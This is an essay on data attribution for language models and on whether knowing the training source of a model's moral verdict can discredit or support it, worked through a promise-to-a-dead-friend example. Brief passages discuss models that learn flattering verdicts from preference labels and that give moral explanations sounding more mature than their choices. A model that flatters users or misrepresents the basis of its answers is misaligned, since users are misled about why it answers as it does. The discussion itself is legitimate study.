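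One response is to treat causal responsibility as a matter of degree. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, hold that a voter is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the number of other things that would have to change before it became decisive. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives each voter in an 11–0 victory a responsibility of 1/6, because five other votes must change before that voter's becomes decisive. Of the 1,000 documents, 999 would have to be removed before the remaining one became decisive, so each has a responsibility of 1/1,000.

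A second example shows that this matches the Shapley value only by coincidence. Suppose the corpus has 11 supporting documents and the verdict needs at least six of them.

| Credit per document | Any one of 1,000 is enough | The verdict needs 6 of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/1,000 | 1/11 |
| Banzhaf value | 2⁻⁹⁹⁹ | about 1/4 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/1,000 | 1/6 |

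These numbers answer different questions, and more accurate measurement wouldn't make them agree.

### Attribution decay in image generators

*Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026, *Nature Communications*) provides the most direct evidence that single sources matter less as datasets grow. Dai and Gifford studied diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, to find out how much a generated image could change if one unit of training data had been missing.

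Retraining a model for every unit would have taken far too much computation, so they designed a model from which any unit's influence can be removed exactly. It averages the predictions of separately trained diffusion models. Each unit of data gets a code of 1s and 0s, and only the components marked 1 train on it. With four components and two 1s per code, there are six possible codes. Discarding components 1 and 2 deletes the unit with code 1100, because the remaining two have never seen it. Every other unit was seen by at least one of the remaining components, because any other code with two 1s has at least one of them in the last two places. With ten 1s per code, 20 components would be enough for 184,756 units.

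Dai and Gifford then regenerated each image from the same starting noise, leaving out one unit at a time. They call the largest change the image's *counterfactual radius*. They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections, and the average radius shrank as the datasets grew, roughly following a power law. The pattern was clearer when they measured changes in pixels (R² = 0.85) than when another model judged changes in meaning (R² = 0.59). The radius also shrank with dataset size when a unit was every photograph of one person or every work by one artist. They call this shrinkage *attribution decay*.

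One image in 162,770 is a smaller deletion than one in 256, which could explain why the radius is smaller in larger datasets. To check, they divided a set of handwritten digits into 96 units that grew with the dataset, so each deletion removed the same share. The radius still fell as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images.

To check whether the ensemble is a fair stand-in for an ordinary model, Dai and Gifford trained 24 conventional diffusion models on the same datasets. A standard measure of image quality rarely differed between the two kinds of model by much more than a factor of two. The ensembles did relatively worse on small datasets, where their images were blurry, and better on large ones. But models of similar quality may not be equally sensitive to individual training images, since averaging might reduce an ensemble's sensitivity. To test this, they trained 1,282 conventional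 models, nearly all of them with one image left out, and found the same decay. They ran this check only on datasets of 256 to 1,024 images, so the claim about conventional models trained on large datasets is still an extrapolation.

Being unattributable is also a matter of degree here. In a version with only black and white pixels, where an image can stay exactly the same, 14 of 3,731 images did so no matter which unit was missing. Whether the rest count as unattributable depends on how small a change is treated as no change.

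In *When AI art has no author* (Gordon, 2026), an article from MIT's news office, Dai argues that data didn't affect an output if removing it leaves the output unchanged. The example of the two stones is a counterexample. It doesn't undermine his further conclusion that it makes little sense to attribute the output to any *one* piece of data, because that conclusion is compatible with many pieces having produced the output together.

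### What carries over to language models

Dai and Gifford suspect that decay happens because training sets repeat their important features in many places. That would be a property of the data, not of diffusion models, so they expect other kinds of model to show decay too. They didn't test language models.

The closest evidence comes from Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They trained 1,000 copies of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Some records were unique, while others had four near-duplicates that differed by one token in the answer. For each record, they compared the models trained on it with those that were not.

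Including a unique record in the training data lowered the model's loss on that record by 1.41 on average, compared with only 0.50 for a record with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the duplicated answers far better, with an average similarity to the true text of 0.36 against 0.07. Repetition therefore helped the models learn the text but reduced the effect of each copy, as the redundancy example predicts. However, Meeus and colleagues were measuring memorization, while the 1,000 documents about promises share a view but not their wording.

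Nobody can yet run the decisive experiment at a realistic size. *LoRIF* includes an exact leave-one-out test on GPT-2 small, in which measuring the effects of 50 text sequences from a training set of 1,024 took 2,550 training runs. A moral verdict, unlike an image, also has only two possible values. Small changes that would show up in an image's pixels will usually leave a verdict of "wrong" unchanged, although they could flip one that was already close to a tie.

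### Asking about groups of documents

The natural reply is to attribute verdicts to groups of documents instead of single ones. Dai and Gifford accept that their results don't rule this out for larger groups, and in the grammar experiments in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, removing 60,000 sentences at once had large effects. The *group influence* of a set of documents is the change in the verdict when the whole set is missing from training. In the redundancy example, it is 1 for the full set of 1,000 documents and 0 for every smaller set.

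Adding up individual scores doesn't give this number. To see how far off the sum can be, suppose the log-odds of "wrong" depend on the number *k* of supporting documents like this:

*m*(*k*) = ln(1 + *k*) − 3.

With 1,000 documents, the log-odds are 3.9, a firm verdict of "wrong". Removing one document lowers them by 0.001, so adding up the individual effects gives a predicted fall of about 1 for removing all 1,000, which would not change the verdict. Removing them all actually lowers the log-odds by 6.9, to −3, and the model answers "permissible". An investigator could remove 980 of the documents without changing the answer, but removing one more would flip it.

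*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) corrects the sum by adding a term for every pair of documents in the group. The term is large when both documents push the model in similar directions. The number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, so these terms can dominate for a big group of similar texts. The corrected estimates tracked the effects of retraining better than plain sums did, for models ranging from logistic regression to a small image network. But such a correction also extrapolates from the finished model. In the invented example, a second-order correction for the number of documents would raise the predicted fall from 1 to about 1.5.

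Summed influence estimates may be better at ranking groups of training examples by their effects than at measuring the size of those effects. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups of training examples for each of five datasets, each group containing up to a quarter of the data. For logistic regressions, the predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small. The strong correlation surprised the researchers, who constructed counterexamples to show that it needn't hold in general.

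Grouping documents brings back some of the old problems, however. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 documents are sermons and 100 are advice columns. Removing either group changes nothing because the other is enough to produce the verdict, so the verdict is overdetermined at the level of groups too. The sermons' total Shapley value is 0.9 if each document counts as a unit, but only 0.5 if each genre does. The question "How much of this verdict comes from religion?" therefore has no answer until someone decides how to divide the corpus, and that decision can determine the answer.

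It is also hard to say where a group ends. For the five grammatical phenomena with enough examples to compare, removing 60,000 sentences that directly showed the phenomenon did less damage than removing 60,000 influential sentences that did not directly show it. If moral learning is similar, deleting every text that says promises to the dead are binding might not change the verdict, because the model could infer it from wills, ghost stories and ordinary talk about keeping one's word.

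A verdict can always be attributed to some source if the group of training documents is made large enough. Dai and Gifford note that one could treat the entire training set as a single unit and attribute every output to it, which would be correct but useless. Researchers have traced moral answers to corpus regions, which are groups of documents that share a topic and a format. These are smaller than the full training set, but a region still has no single author whose reliability anyone could check, and its documents may support the same verdict for incompatible reasons. Removing a region would also remove much besides its moral content. A model trained without religious text would lack much of its vocabulary for vows and duties, and might answer differently because of poorer comprehension of the question. And if the source is a whole culture's habit of condemning broken promises, the user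 learns little new from the attribution.

A verdict can lack a particular source among the training documents and still have one further back, if the documents behind it share an origin. Suppose the 1,000 documents are example replies written by contractors who all followed one sentence in a style guide. No single reply makes a difference to the verdict, but the sentence does, because changing it would change all 1,000 replies. The same is true of an advice column that hundreds of websites copied. Attribution methods can't find this kind of source because they search only the training data.

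### Commonplace and unusual verdicts

The no-source view is most convincing for verdicts that nearly everyone shares. Suppose instead that the model says the woman may break her promise if she first reads the poems aloud at her friend's grave. If only three documents in the corpus contain such a rule, they might well be the source. On the same logarithmic curve, removing one of the three lowers the log-odds by 0.29, nearly 300 times the effect of removing one of 1,000. Even if any one of the three is enough to produce the verdict, so that each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, a person can read all three and remove them together.

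Meeus and colleagues' results fit this contrast. For unique records, the most influential training record had about nine times the influence of the next, while for records with near-duplicates it had only 1.3 times the influence. Grosse and colleagues found that influence follows a power law, which is also consistent with a few passages having far more influence than the rest.

Rare sources can also be easier to find. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* taught a language model invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it put only about 45% of them in its top 50. The same change lowered TRAK's score from about 90% to below 10%.

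Part of that decline comes from a fault in the methods. The usual gradient for a word contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives the word, so a statement the model has learned thoroughly gets a score close to zero. Steven Yu and colleagues, who ran the experiment, removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, this raised the success rate of a plain gradient comparison from 1% to 100%. Better methods can therefore recover the documents in a redundant group, even though no single one of them is necessary.

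Even a widely shared verdict may have a particular source, because its firmness may come from a small set of example replies. An investigator could test this by removing the highest-scoring documents from each training stage in growing batches and retraining after each batch. The verdict has a particular source if its log-odds drop sharply after the first few documents are removed, but not if they barely change until most of the supporting text is gone.

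## The case that a known source can discredit or support a verdict

In the promise case, the user might learn from a successful trace that the model answers "wrong" mainly because of a few hundred preference labels. The most detailed philosophical work on what such a finding might imply concerns human morality and its evolutionary origins.

### The debunking argument

Kahane reduces debunking arguments to two premises and a conclusion:

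1. **Causal premise.** Some process explains why a person believes a claim.
2. **Epistemic premise.** That process is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth of such claims.
3. **Conclusion.** The person's belief is unjustified.

The causal premise requires more than an odd cause somewhere in the belief's history. With more musical talent, Einstein might never have taken up physics, but nobody thinks this counts against relativity. Kahane therefore requires the off-track process to leave no room for one that tracks the truth. One of his examples is the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. This would not debunk those views if the disease only drew Marx's attention to something he had good reasons to believe, or if it started the belief and good reasons then sustained it.

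The conclusion is also limited, because a debunked belief can still be true. Kahane points out that both sides of a dispute may hold their beliefs for reasons that don't track the truth. A user who stops trusting the model's answer that breaking the promise is wrong has not learned from this that breaking it is permissible.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses natural selection to supply the premises. People nearly everywhere judge that they should protect their children and repay those who help them, and ancestors inclined to judge this way left more descendants. Moral realists think that some moral truths hold independently of anyone's attitudes. Natural selection either had some relation to those truths or had none. If it had none, evolved judgments could match the truths only by luck, just as a boat pushed around by wind and tides could reach Bermuda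 only by luck. If it had one, the realist has to explain it, and the obvious explanation is that grasping moral truths helped people survive. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better, namely that judging that one should help one's helpers led people to do so, which helped them survive and reproduce whether or not the judgment was true.

Street responds to the objection that people reflect on their values and correct them. She argues that reflection only tests some moral judgments against others, so if all of them are contaminated, the ones used to correct the rest are contaminated too.

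Richard Joyce, also in 2006, argued from similar premises that nobody has grounds for their moral beliefs. According to Kumar and May's *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (2019), he compared such beliefs to a belief about history that someone got by swallowing a pill. Street, by contrast, finds this sceptical conclusion so implausible that she rejects realism instead.

Prescott-Couch separates "off-track" arguments, which attack the justification of a belief, from "explanatory" ones, which conclude that a kind of fact does not exist because it isn't needed to explain anything. Tracing training data could help only with the first kind, because finding the documents behind a chatbot's answer would not show whether moral facts exist.

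### The premise that attribution could supply

Street, Joyce and Kahane were writing about people. Extended to the promise verdict, the argument would look like this:

1. **Causal premise.** A set of preference labels is the main reason why the model answers "wrong".
2. **Tracking premise.** The process that produced those labels did not respond to moral reasons.
3. **Conclusion.** The model's answer gives the user little or no reason to think that breaking the promise is wrong.

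The conclusion now concerns the user instead of the believer, because it is unclear whether a model has beliefs that could be justified. The user's reliance on the model's answer can be unjustified whether or not the model has such beliefs.

Attribution could make a real contribution by supplying the first premise, which is the speculative one in arguments about evolution, but it cannot supply the second premise by itself. A label has the same effect on the model whether the contractor who chose it thought carefully about promises or picked the longer answer to finish early. To find out which happened, an investigator would need the contractors' instructions and working conditions, and would have to compare their choices with good moral judgment.

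That comparison is a moral matter, so Kumar and May call the second premise normative. In their example, research might show that racial bias drives people's judgments of blame. This would undermine the judgments only if race is irrelevant to blame, which is obviously true but isn't an experimental finding. They add that whether a debunking argument succeeds depends partly on whether its normative premise is more plausible than the beliefs being challenged.

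A high influence score is also not enough for the first premise, since Kumar and May require the defective process to be a *main basis* of the belief. They discuss experiments in which people's moral judgments shifted with the order or wording of the questions, which are plainly irrelevant to right and wrong. But in the vast majority of the studies that one philosopher had cited as grounds for doubt, the average answer did not change. Kumar and May call the general trade-off the debunker's dilemma, meaning that a process is rarely both clearly defective and a major influence on a large class of moral beliefs.

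Critics of language models seem to face the same dilemma. Pretraining on human writing is surely a main basis of a model's verdicts, but it isn't obviously defective, because that writing includes much careful moral argument. A label that rewards the longer answer is obviously defective, but it may have had very little effect on the promise verdict. And if Street's argument discredits a model's verdicts because they come from human writing, it also discredits the judgments of the people who wrote it, so the user would have no reason to trust the model less than a friend.

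*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) discusses arguments of this type about whether language models have minds. Many sceptics argue that a model only appears to reason, because it learned to predict text full of reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for such an argument. The training explanation must compete with the one it is supposed to replace, and it must be the better of the two. "It learned to predict text" often meets neither condition. Predicting the last word of a syllogism is a reasoning task, so the training could have taught the model to reason. The explanation also fits any output, so it doesn't predict any particular one.

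Both conditions seem to apply equally to moral verdicts. The explanation that a model learned from human text that promises are binding does not compete with the explanation that its verdict tracks reasons, because learning from text may be how the model came to track them. A more specific trace could provide a competing explanation that can be tested, such as that the verdict comes from labels that favoured long answers. In that case, models trained on pairs of equally long answers should give the verdict less firmly. They should give it no less firmly if it comes from the moral content of the pairs.

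### Discrediting some verdicts and keeping others

Kumar and May escape the dilemma by targeting small classes of belief and showing that people treat like cases differently for no good reason. For a language model, natural targets would be verdicts that come from labels rewarding length, flattery or politeness.

Suppose a reward model scores the answer "wrong" 0.9 points higher than "permissible" on a question about promises, which gives "wrong" a predicted win rate of 71%. In the preference pairs about promises, the condemning answer was usually the longer one. If an auditor rewrites the two answers to the same length and the gap shrinks to 0.1, or 52%, length was the main basis for the preference, and a verdict that the language model learned from it is suspect. If the gap falls only to 0.8, or 69%, length played a part but doesn't discredit the verdict. The auditor could repeat the check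 for verdicts about lying or theft, and the outcome might vary from one verdict to another.

Flattery is harder to isolate. Training on labels that rewarded comforting answers would push the model towards "permissible" if the woman asks whether she may break her promise, and towards "wrong" if the dead friend's sister asks. A verdict that changes with the person asking is therefore a warning sign, but only a trace could show that flattering labels were the cause. Politeness is even harder to isolate, because a gentle answer to a grieving person may also be the morally better one. The critic would have to show that the labels changed the verdict and not just its tone.

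Kahane doubts that evolutionary debunking can stay selective. He notes that anyone who dismisses an opponent's view because it was shaped by an influence that doesn't track the truth should first rule out a similar influence on their own. Peter Singer traces common beliefs about suicide and euthanasia to two thousand years of Christianity, but Nietzsche would have seen Singer's own utilitarianism as a leftover of Christian morality. A similar risk arises with a model if the same contractors, working under the same instructions, labelled every moral question. A critic who rejects the model's verdict of "wrong" in the promise case because of how the contractors worked can't then cite its verdict on factory farming just because they like that verdict better.

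Kahane also thinks that evolutionary debunking presupposes objective moral truths, since without them there is nothing for the process to miss. Kumar and May disagree, because any plausible account of morality leaves room for error and groundless belief. They seem to be right in the case of length. Even people who think that morality depends on human attitudes will agree that breaking a promise doesn't become worse just because the answer condemning it is longer.

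*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) comes close to a selective argument about language models. It examined the moral explanations of 13 models and found that some gave justifications typical of a high stage of moral development for choices typical of a low one. Its hypothesis, which it calls "moral ventriloquism", is that alignment training teaches models to talk like mature moral reasoners without the development that normally lies behind such talk. If true, this would discredit a model's explanations more than its verdicts, but nobody could confirm that alignment training is the cause without tracing the explanations to particular training data.

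The other paper, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), describes a model that was trained with rewards for good moral arguments and that itself judged which of two arguments was better. The paper acknowledges the risk that such training selects for how arguments sound, and its subtitle describes the resulting model as "decisive but pliable". Street's point about contaminated tools applies here because the same training produced both the judge and the arguments.

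### Sources that support a verdict

In *Rational Rules* (2021), the philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that parts of ordinary morality have "rational credentials" because people rationally infer them from the evidence they receive. Much of his case rests on the size principle. Under this principle, when several hypotheses fit the evidence and the smaller ones lie inside the larger ones, the smallest is the most probable. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, took the principle from research on how people learn words.

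May's *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023) explains this with dice. A friend picks a die with somewhere between 6 and 10 sides, rolls it 12 times and gets a number below 6 every time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls. But each particular result has a probability of 1/6 on a six-sided die and 1/10 on a ten-sided one, so the 12 rolls favour the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by (10/6)¹², or about 460 to 1.

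In one of the theory's own examples, children hear that they shouldn't break promises. This fits both a narrow rule against breaking one's own promises and a wide rule that everybody should minimize promise-breaking. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that under the wide rule half of all the scoldings a child hears would be for failing to stop someone else from breaking a promise. If a child hears ten scoldings, all for breaking their own promises, that evidence is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as probable under the narrow rule as under the wide one. Inferring the narrow rule is then statistically sound, and Nichols thinks this defends common moral distinctions against the charge that they are mere emotional reflexes.

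A language model also infers patterns from examples, so a similar defence might be available for some of its verdicts. The defence would have two weak points. First, the calculation assumes that the examples are a fair sample of what the rule forbids, but developers choose what goes into post-training. If they asked contractors only for stories about people who break their own promises, the absence of other stories reflects the assignment, not the rule. The second weakness, which May raises about children, is that the evidence is mostly what parents or society *call* a violation, and this need not be a good guide to ethics. Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, mentions that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders. A child who hears only about thefts within the group would be rational to infer that rule.

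Reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually produces true beliefs, gives more direct support to arguments from origins. A trace could identify the process behind a verdict, and the user could then check how often that process gets answers right. This check requires cases with known answers, and in ethics those are the easy ones. Contractors who label 99% of the easy cases correctly may still do badly on harder ones, such as promises to the dead. The success rate also depends on how broadly one describes the process, since "learning from human labels", "learning from this company's labels" and "learning from labels on promise cases" could have very different rates.

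Queloz's *The Practical Origins of Ideas* (2021) examines another kind of vindicating genealogy, which explains a concept by the human needs it serves. Hume, for example, explained promising by how it lets people cooperate over time. Queloz thinks such an account can strengthen people's confidence in a practice as a whole but does not justify particular applications of a concept. He illustrates the difference with the trial of Oscar Wilde, who didn't dispute that the word "blasphemous" fitted a certain story but replied that it was not a word of his. Tracing a model's talk of promises to texts about trust and cooperation could therefore support its use of the concept without supporting the answer "wrong" about the dying friend.

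Knowing what a concept is for could count against a verdict that applies it. Queloz thinks this knowledge also reveals where people apply the concept pointlessly. For example, someone might argue that keeping a promise to a man who has since died no longer helps anyone cooperate, though someone else could reply that the dying can rely on promises only if the living keep them.

It also matters whose needs a source serves. If a model learned to stay neutral because neutrality spares its developer complaints, that explains the habit but gives the user no reason to value it. Queloz (2020) argues, against a widespread view, that origins can bear on reasons. *How far can genealogies affect the space of reasons?* (2024) accepts that vindicating genealogies provide reasons but finds it ambiguous what those reasons are for.

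### What a vindicating trace would contain

These accounts concern people and their concepts, and none includes a test for training data. But together they suggest what a trace would have to show to support the promise verdict.

To support a verdict, the influential documents should contain arguments. A thousand documents that only assert that promises are binding would show only that the opinion is common. Better sources would respond to objections and explain why a promise to a poet about his poems might still be binding after his death, perhaps because he had an interest in what happened to them.

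The example replies should also cover varied cases. If 100 replies all condemn a broken promise, a model can match them by answering "wrong" whenever the word "promise" appears. Another 100 might condemn 50 broken promises and excuse 50, depending on whether the friend had released the woman from her promise, whether he had pressured her, or whether keeping her word would ruin her. To match these, a model needs to be somewhat sensitive to those differences.

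Corrected errors would be even better evidence, because they bear directly on whether reasons can change the source's judgments. An annotation log might show that two contractors disagreed about a promise made under pressure, and that one changed the label after the other gave a reason. This would suggest that someone might also have noticed if promises to the dead were not binding. A log in which a supervisor settles every dispute by citing the style guide would not support that inference.

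All this material must have caused the verdict, because good arguments in the corpus don't support it if the model learned its answer elsewhere. An investigator could test this by removing the 50 replies that excuse a broken promise and retraining the model. If the new model condemns the woman even when her friend had released her from the promise, and the original model did not, then the varied cases helped cause the original verdict.

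### How far a finding should move the user

Kahane thinks that when off-track influence is a matter of degree, it should lead to "a proportional lowering of justification". Probabilities can express this, although the numbers here are invented.

Before any trace, the user gives the promise verdict a 0.5 probability of tracking reasons. A bad source, meaning one that doesn't respond to moral reasons, lies behind 20% of the verdicts that track reasons and 60% of those that do not. (The 20% are verdicts like Marx's belief in the kinder story, where something better took over from a poor start.) If the user learns for certain that the source is bad, Bayes' rule gives

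P(tracks | bad source) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

That is a large drop. But the user has only an attribution tool, and such tools make mistakes. Say that this one reports a bad source in 60% of the cases where there is one and in 30% of the cases where there isn't. Then

P(report | tracks) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36

P(report | does not track) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48

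P(tracks | report) = 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.48) ≈ 0.43.

(The two priors of 0.5 cancel in the last line.) The report moves the user by 7 percentage points instead of 25, because it raises the probability of a bad source only from 40% to 57%. The same figures also give the value of good news:

| What the user learns | Probability that the verdict tracks reasons |
|---|---|
| The source is certainly bad | 0.25 |
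| The tool reports a bad source | 0.43 |
| Nothing | 0.50 |
| The tool reports no bad source | 0.55 |
| The source is certainly not bad | 0.67 |

Reducing false alarms would improve the tool more than catching more bad sources would. With a detection rate of 90% and the false-alarm rate still at 30%, a report lowers the probability to 0.39. With the original detection rate and a false-alarm rate of only 5%, a report lowers the probability to 0.30.

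Choosing which tool's result to report removes nearly all of that result's value as evidence. If an investigator runs ten tools as accurate as the original, with independent errors, and announces that at least one found a bad source, the probability stays just below 0.50, because at least one of the ten would almost always find one.

The figures of 20% and 60% express the tracking premise as numbers, and no attribution tool can supply them. If bad sources were equally common behind both kinds of verdict, even a perfect trace would leave the user's probability at 0.5. Researchers could estimate the two figures by training many small models on labels of known quality and testing whether each model's verdicts change when the morally relevant facts do.

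## The case that a source says little about whether a verdict tracks reasons

A user can test whether a verdict changes when the morally relevant facts change without knowing anything about the training data. In the promise case, the user could add that the friend had released the woman from her promise before he died, ask again and compare the answers. This suggests a more basic objection to tracing. Someone could accept that influence scores are accurate and that one essay produced the answer "wrong", and still think the user has learned little about what matters, which is whether that answer tracks reasons.

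### Varying the data and varying the case

Let *m*(*D*, *x*) be the log-odds of "wrong" that a model trained on data *D* gives in case *x*. Attribution holds the case fixed and varies the data:

effect of document *z* = *m*(*D*, *x*) − *m*(*D* without *z*, *x*).

Reason-tracking is about holding the trained model fixed and varying the case:

effect of a feature = *m*(*D*, *x*) − *m*(*D*, *x*′),

where *x*′ is the same case with that feature changed.

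Two invented models show how verdicts can share a source when only one of them tracks reasons. Both models learned from an essay arguing that a woman's promise to a dying friend about his poems binds her because he relied on it and cared what happened to them. One model, the Repeater, learned only the essay's conclusion, that breaking such a promise is wrong. The other, the Applier, learned the argument, which no longer holds if the friend released her from the promise. The models might differ because one is larger or because the rest of their training data differed. The table gives the log-odds of "wrong".

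| Model | Original case | Friend released her |
|---|---|---|
| Repeater, trained with the essay | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Repeater, trained without it | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Applier, trained with the essay | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| Applier, trained without it | 1.2 | 0.2 |

In the original case, the essay raises the log-odds by 0.8 in both models, so a perfect attribution method would give it the same score in both. But when the woman is released from her promise, the Applier's answer changes to "permissible" and the Repeater's stays the same.

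Models trained on different sources can also give the same answers. A third model could learn from 1,000 labelled examples of kept, broken and cancelled promises, without ever seeing the essay, and still match the Applier in every case. Testing it on more cases would never reveal that it had learned from a different source. Attribution and behavioural testing therefore cannot replace each other, even when both are free of error.

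A source can support a conclusion about whether a verdict tracks reasons without entailing it. An essay full of arguments seems more likely than a slogan to produce an Applier, because a slogan contains no argument to learn. The earlier invented example allowed for this, since learning for certain that the source was bad lowered the chance that the verdict tracks reasons from 0.50 to 0.25. But suppose the user then runs a set of changed cases, which 90% of reason-tracking verdicts pass and only 10% of the others. If passing doesn't otherwise depend on the source, a pass multiplies the odds that the verdict tracks reasons by nine, whether the source was good or bad.

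| What the user knows about the source | No tests | One set passed | Two sets passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly bad | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Once a user has tested the model on two sets of cases, knowing the source of a verdict adds little evidence about whether it tracks reasons. The source matters more for kinds of cases the user hasn't tested. If every influential example reply was about a promise between friends, for instance, the user has a good reason to test a case about a promise to a stranger next.

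### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief by its origin when the origin is irrelevant. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, dates the term to the 1920s or 1930s, when it meant confusing a scientific theory's logical structure with its history. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, connects it to the distinction between how someone discovers an idea and how they justify it, a distinction widely accepted since Hans Reichenbach's 1938 work.

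*Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (American Philosophical Association blog, 2021) gives the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this history to argue against bans elsewhere. But smoke harms bystanders regardless of who passed the first ban. Similarly, promises to the dead would be no less binding if the contractor who wrote the most influential example reply turned out to be cruel.

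Klement accepts some arguments from a belief's origin. If a belief comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as looking at a nearby cat in daylight, it is probably true. Arguing that a belief is *false* because of its origin is much harder, because the process would have to be wrong more often than it is right, which Klement calls "anti-reliable". Most unreliable processes are just haphazard. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, is still right about half the time on yes/no questions.

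Suppose the user starts with even odds on whether breaking the promise is wrong. If the labels behind the model's answer are right 90% of the time, the answer "wrong" raises the probability that it is wrong to 0.9. If the labels are right half the time, the probability stays at 0.5. The answer would give the user a reason to lean towards "permissible" only if the labels were usually mistaken, say 70% of the time.

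It is therefore fair to accuse anyone who infers that a verdict is false from its disreputable source of the genetic fallacy. The accusation has little force against a careful debunking argument, which concludes only that the verdict has lost support. Klement's good arguments from origins are also of limited use here, because they concern whether a verdict is true rather than whether it tracks reasons. If the labels are right 90% of the time, the answer "wrong" is probably correct whether it comes from the Repeater or the Applier.

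### When learning a cause should lower confidence

Every belief has some causes unrelated to its truth, so we need a way to tell which of them matter. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones, while Harvard students tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, apparently because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him.

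White (2010) begins *You just believe that because* with the example of his belief that Tom's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory helps cause his belief and is also a good reason for it, so learning the cause gives him no reason to doubt the belief.

Vavova (2016) reports in *Irrelevant Influences* that White traces the worry in cases like Cohen's to disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled because capable people at Harvard reached the opposite conclusion, or would have reached it if there had been graduate students there. White is also suspicious of any rule that requires people to prove their reliability on independent grounds, because it would rule out almost every belief.

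Vavova thinks the problem is evidence of error, and disagreement is just one kind of such evidence. In her main example, people in an experiment watch a video, read some data on pet therapy and become convinced that it works. They then learn that half of them were shown subliminal cues in the video that primed them to read the data that way. Each has a 50% chance of having been primed, and should become less confident even if nobody disagrees. Replying "Pet therapy does work, so luckily I wasn't primed" would not help, because it assumes the belief in question.

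Her principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or the arguments for it. The principle avoids general scepticism because merely lacking proof of one's reliability doesn't require revision.

In the promise case, learning that contractors' labels caused the verdict would not give the user a reason to revise it. The user would have one after learning that the contractors had been told to prefer sterner answers, and might have one after learning that another company's labels, produced with equal care, had led its model to the opposite verdict. The user could not dismiss either discovery by arguing that breaking the promise is wrong and the model must therefore have learned the right lesson from the labels.

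Vavova's argument shows that it would be a mistake to ignore sources altogether. But the user can rerun the model's judgment on an altered case, which her subjects can't easily do with their own judgment on altered data. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which discovering an irrelevant influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. He thinks the discovery can still be a reason to investigate. With a model, the obvious way to investigate is to change the facts of the case and see whether the verdict changes.

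### What caused a verdict and what it rests on

Something can also cause a belief without being a reason for which anyone holds it. Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* illustrates the difference with an example from Alvin Plantinga. Someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause that belief, but it isn't his evidence for it. Likewise, an essay on promises could push a model towards answering "wrong" just by repeating the word, and the verdict would then not rest on the essay's argument.

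*A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* describes two people, Anna and Barry, who have equally good evidence for the same belief. Only Anna bases her belief on that evidence, which makes her belief better than Barry's. Similarly, a model whose training corpus contains excellent arguments about promises could still reach its verdicts about promises without basing them on those arguments.

Several accounts of basing suggest tests that vary the case. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes one on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses Kevin McCain's account, on which the question is whether intervening on the reason would change the belief. To apply either to a model, the user could change the story so that the dying friend no longer cared what happened to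 his poems, then see whether "wrong" becomes less likely. The result would be evidence about whether the verdict depends on the friend's wishes, even though it would show nothing about how the model was trained.

Some philosophers give past causes a larger role. Most people have forgotten how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, yet they seem justified in believing it, perhaps because the belief still rests on the forgotten reason. By analogy, a model's verdict might rest on a training document that the model can't recall. But the document would then support a stored conclusion, which is all the Repeater has.

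The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a further distinction, between structuring and triggering causes, that helps to separate the two measurements. An electrician who wires a doorbell is a structuring cause of its ringing, and a visitor who presses the button is a triggering cause. Training documents are structuring causes of a verdict, and the facts in the prompt are triggering causes. We can test whether a verdict responds to those facts without tracing the training documents, just as we can press the button to test the bell without finding out who wired it.

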